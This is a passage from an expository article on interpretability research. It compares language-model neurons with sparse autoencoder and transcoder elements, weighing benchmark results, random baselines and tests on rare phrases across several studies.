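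The same pattern appeared in other models. Adding further corrections for individual neurons improved the reconstruction but not the predictions. The researchers conclude that part of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

The neurons' advantage in prediction is less certain, because the researchers trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence, the same measure they used for the comparison, and the public transcoders got no such correction. A fairer test would add the same kind of matrix to each transcoder and train it on the same objective. Without that test, we can't conclude that neurons retain more than a transcoder could. But a few dozen neurons per layer still retain most of what prediction requires, which is surprising if neurons are supposed to be the wrong unit.

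### Scores that random units can match

Ye and colleagues tested neurons with SAEBench, a set of automated tests designed for SAEs. They used all the neurons in a layer, and also a sparse version that kept only the ten most active on each token. One of the tests, sparse probing, trains a classifier to recognise properties such as sentiment from a few units. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in a middle layer of two models, and for models with random weights.

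| Units | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE elements | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| Transcoder elements | 0.854 | not tested |
| All neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.768 | 0.832 |
| Model with random weights | 0.798 | 0.837 |

Neurons perform almost as well as the learned elements if the classifier can choose from all the neurons. Keeping only ten neurons per token lowers performance by several points and explains just 16% and 24% of the variance. But ten is a severe limit, and Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend about 64.

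The last row is a reason to interpret this test cautiously, because a model with random weights, which has learned nothing about sentiment, beats the ten most active neurons of the trained models. Much of the accuracy must come from information in the input words, which almost any set of activations preserves.

Another SAEBench test measures absorption, which occurs when a simple concept, such as words starting with "S", is split among several elements. Neurons scored almost 0, the best possible score, while SAE elements scored 0.087 and 0.097. Ye and colleagues count this as an advantage of neurons. But the models with random weights also scored close to 0, so a low score may only mean that no unit cleanly represented the letter.

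Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs with three partly random versions. In the first, the dictionary elements stay fixed at random directions and only the encoder learns. In the second, the detecting directions are random and fixed, and the SAE learns the thresholds and the dictionary elements. In the third, each dictionary element can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. They trained all of them on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B and repeated some experiments on Llama 3 8B.

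| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third baseline is only partly random. An element can be 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times any direction at a right angle to it. It can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with the direction that training pushes it towards, about 30 times the typical similarity between two random directions in this space. The other baselines also learn half of what an ordinary SAE learns. So the results show that these scores hardly change when an important part of the dictionary is arbitrary, but not that SAEs are no better than chance.

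The differences between SAE elements and neurons are just as small. In Gemma 2 2B, SAE elements beat neurons by 0.019 on sparse probing in tests by Ye and colleagues, while a fully trained SAE beat its partly random versions by 0.03 in tests by Korznikov and colleagues. The two studies used different SAEs, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, a lead of 0.02 or 0.03 on such a test is weak evidence that one unit is closer than the other to what the model has learned.

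Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them for each input. Some directions occurred in 6% of inputs and others in only about three in a million. Four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them, while another type recovered 3 of the 3,200. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well while finding almost none of the true directions, though this depends heavily on the type of SAE.

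*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used a different kind of random control. It tested the 512 most active elements of an SAE for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on predicting whether a film review was positive. Each element was given a "knockoff", an artificial variable with the same correlations to the other elements but no information of its own about the review's label. A classifier then predicted the label from the elements and knockoffs together. An element passed if its weight in the classifier exceeded its knockoff's by a margin set so that at most about 10% of the passes should be false. Of the 512, 129 passed.

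Enkhbayar's description of the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow, because an element that accurately detects Arabic script should fail a test about English film reviews. The method is a sensible way to find elements that matter for a given task, and it would work equally well for neurons, but it can't be used to determine whether an element is real.

### Where dictionaries still do better

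Someone who prefers dictionaries could accept most of these results but object that they come from where neurons do best. In the early layers of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, neuron features account for almost none of the transcoder's activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may mix more concepts, which would make copying them less useful for a transcoder. If so, a researcher might need different units for different layers.

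Dictionaries also do better with rare concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security". For each phrase, they chose the unit in the first six layers that best separated text containing the phrase from text containing only one of its words. They then checked the text that activated this unit most. In Gemma 3 4B, that text contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder elements and for none of the neurons.

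The neurons did carry some information about the phrases. In each of these layers, eight neurons together separated the two kinds of text almost perfectly, with an average AUC of at least 0.98, while a single neuron averaged between 0.85 and 0.89. So the layer seems to spread information about each phrase over several neurons, each of which responds more strongly to something else. Researchers invented dictionaries for this situation.

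But the result depends on the transcoder. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for a transcoder trained to work at several dictionary sizes, 2.6% for an ordinary one, and 0.6% for neurons, though both transcoders separated the texts about equally well. It is also unclear whether the model itself uses a separate direction for each phrase. A transcoder with 262,000 elements can give a phrase its own element even if the block never processes the phrase as a unit, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model represents such features.

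More neurons might narrow the gap. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each layer's MLP into many small blocks and uses only a few for each token. It has about nine times as many neurons per layer as Gemma 3 4B, and its best neurons matched the phrase in 20.1% of cases.

The remaining argument concerns a neuron's weaker activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a language model ten pieces of text for each of two units and asked it which unit a further piece belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder elements when all the text came from the top of each unit's activation range, but noticeably worse when it came from the whole range.

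A neuron can be among the 64 most active in its layer on a token and still be far below its own maximum, so a description based on its strongest activations may not apply to that token. This is a serious problem for anyone who explains circuits with neurons. For example, when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and each also responds to unrelated things. Transcoder elements in the same layer combine two to four neurons each, and some of them respond only to red.
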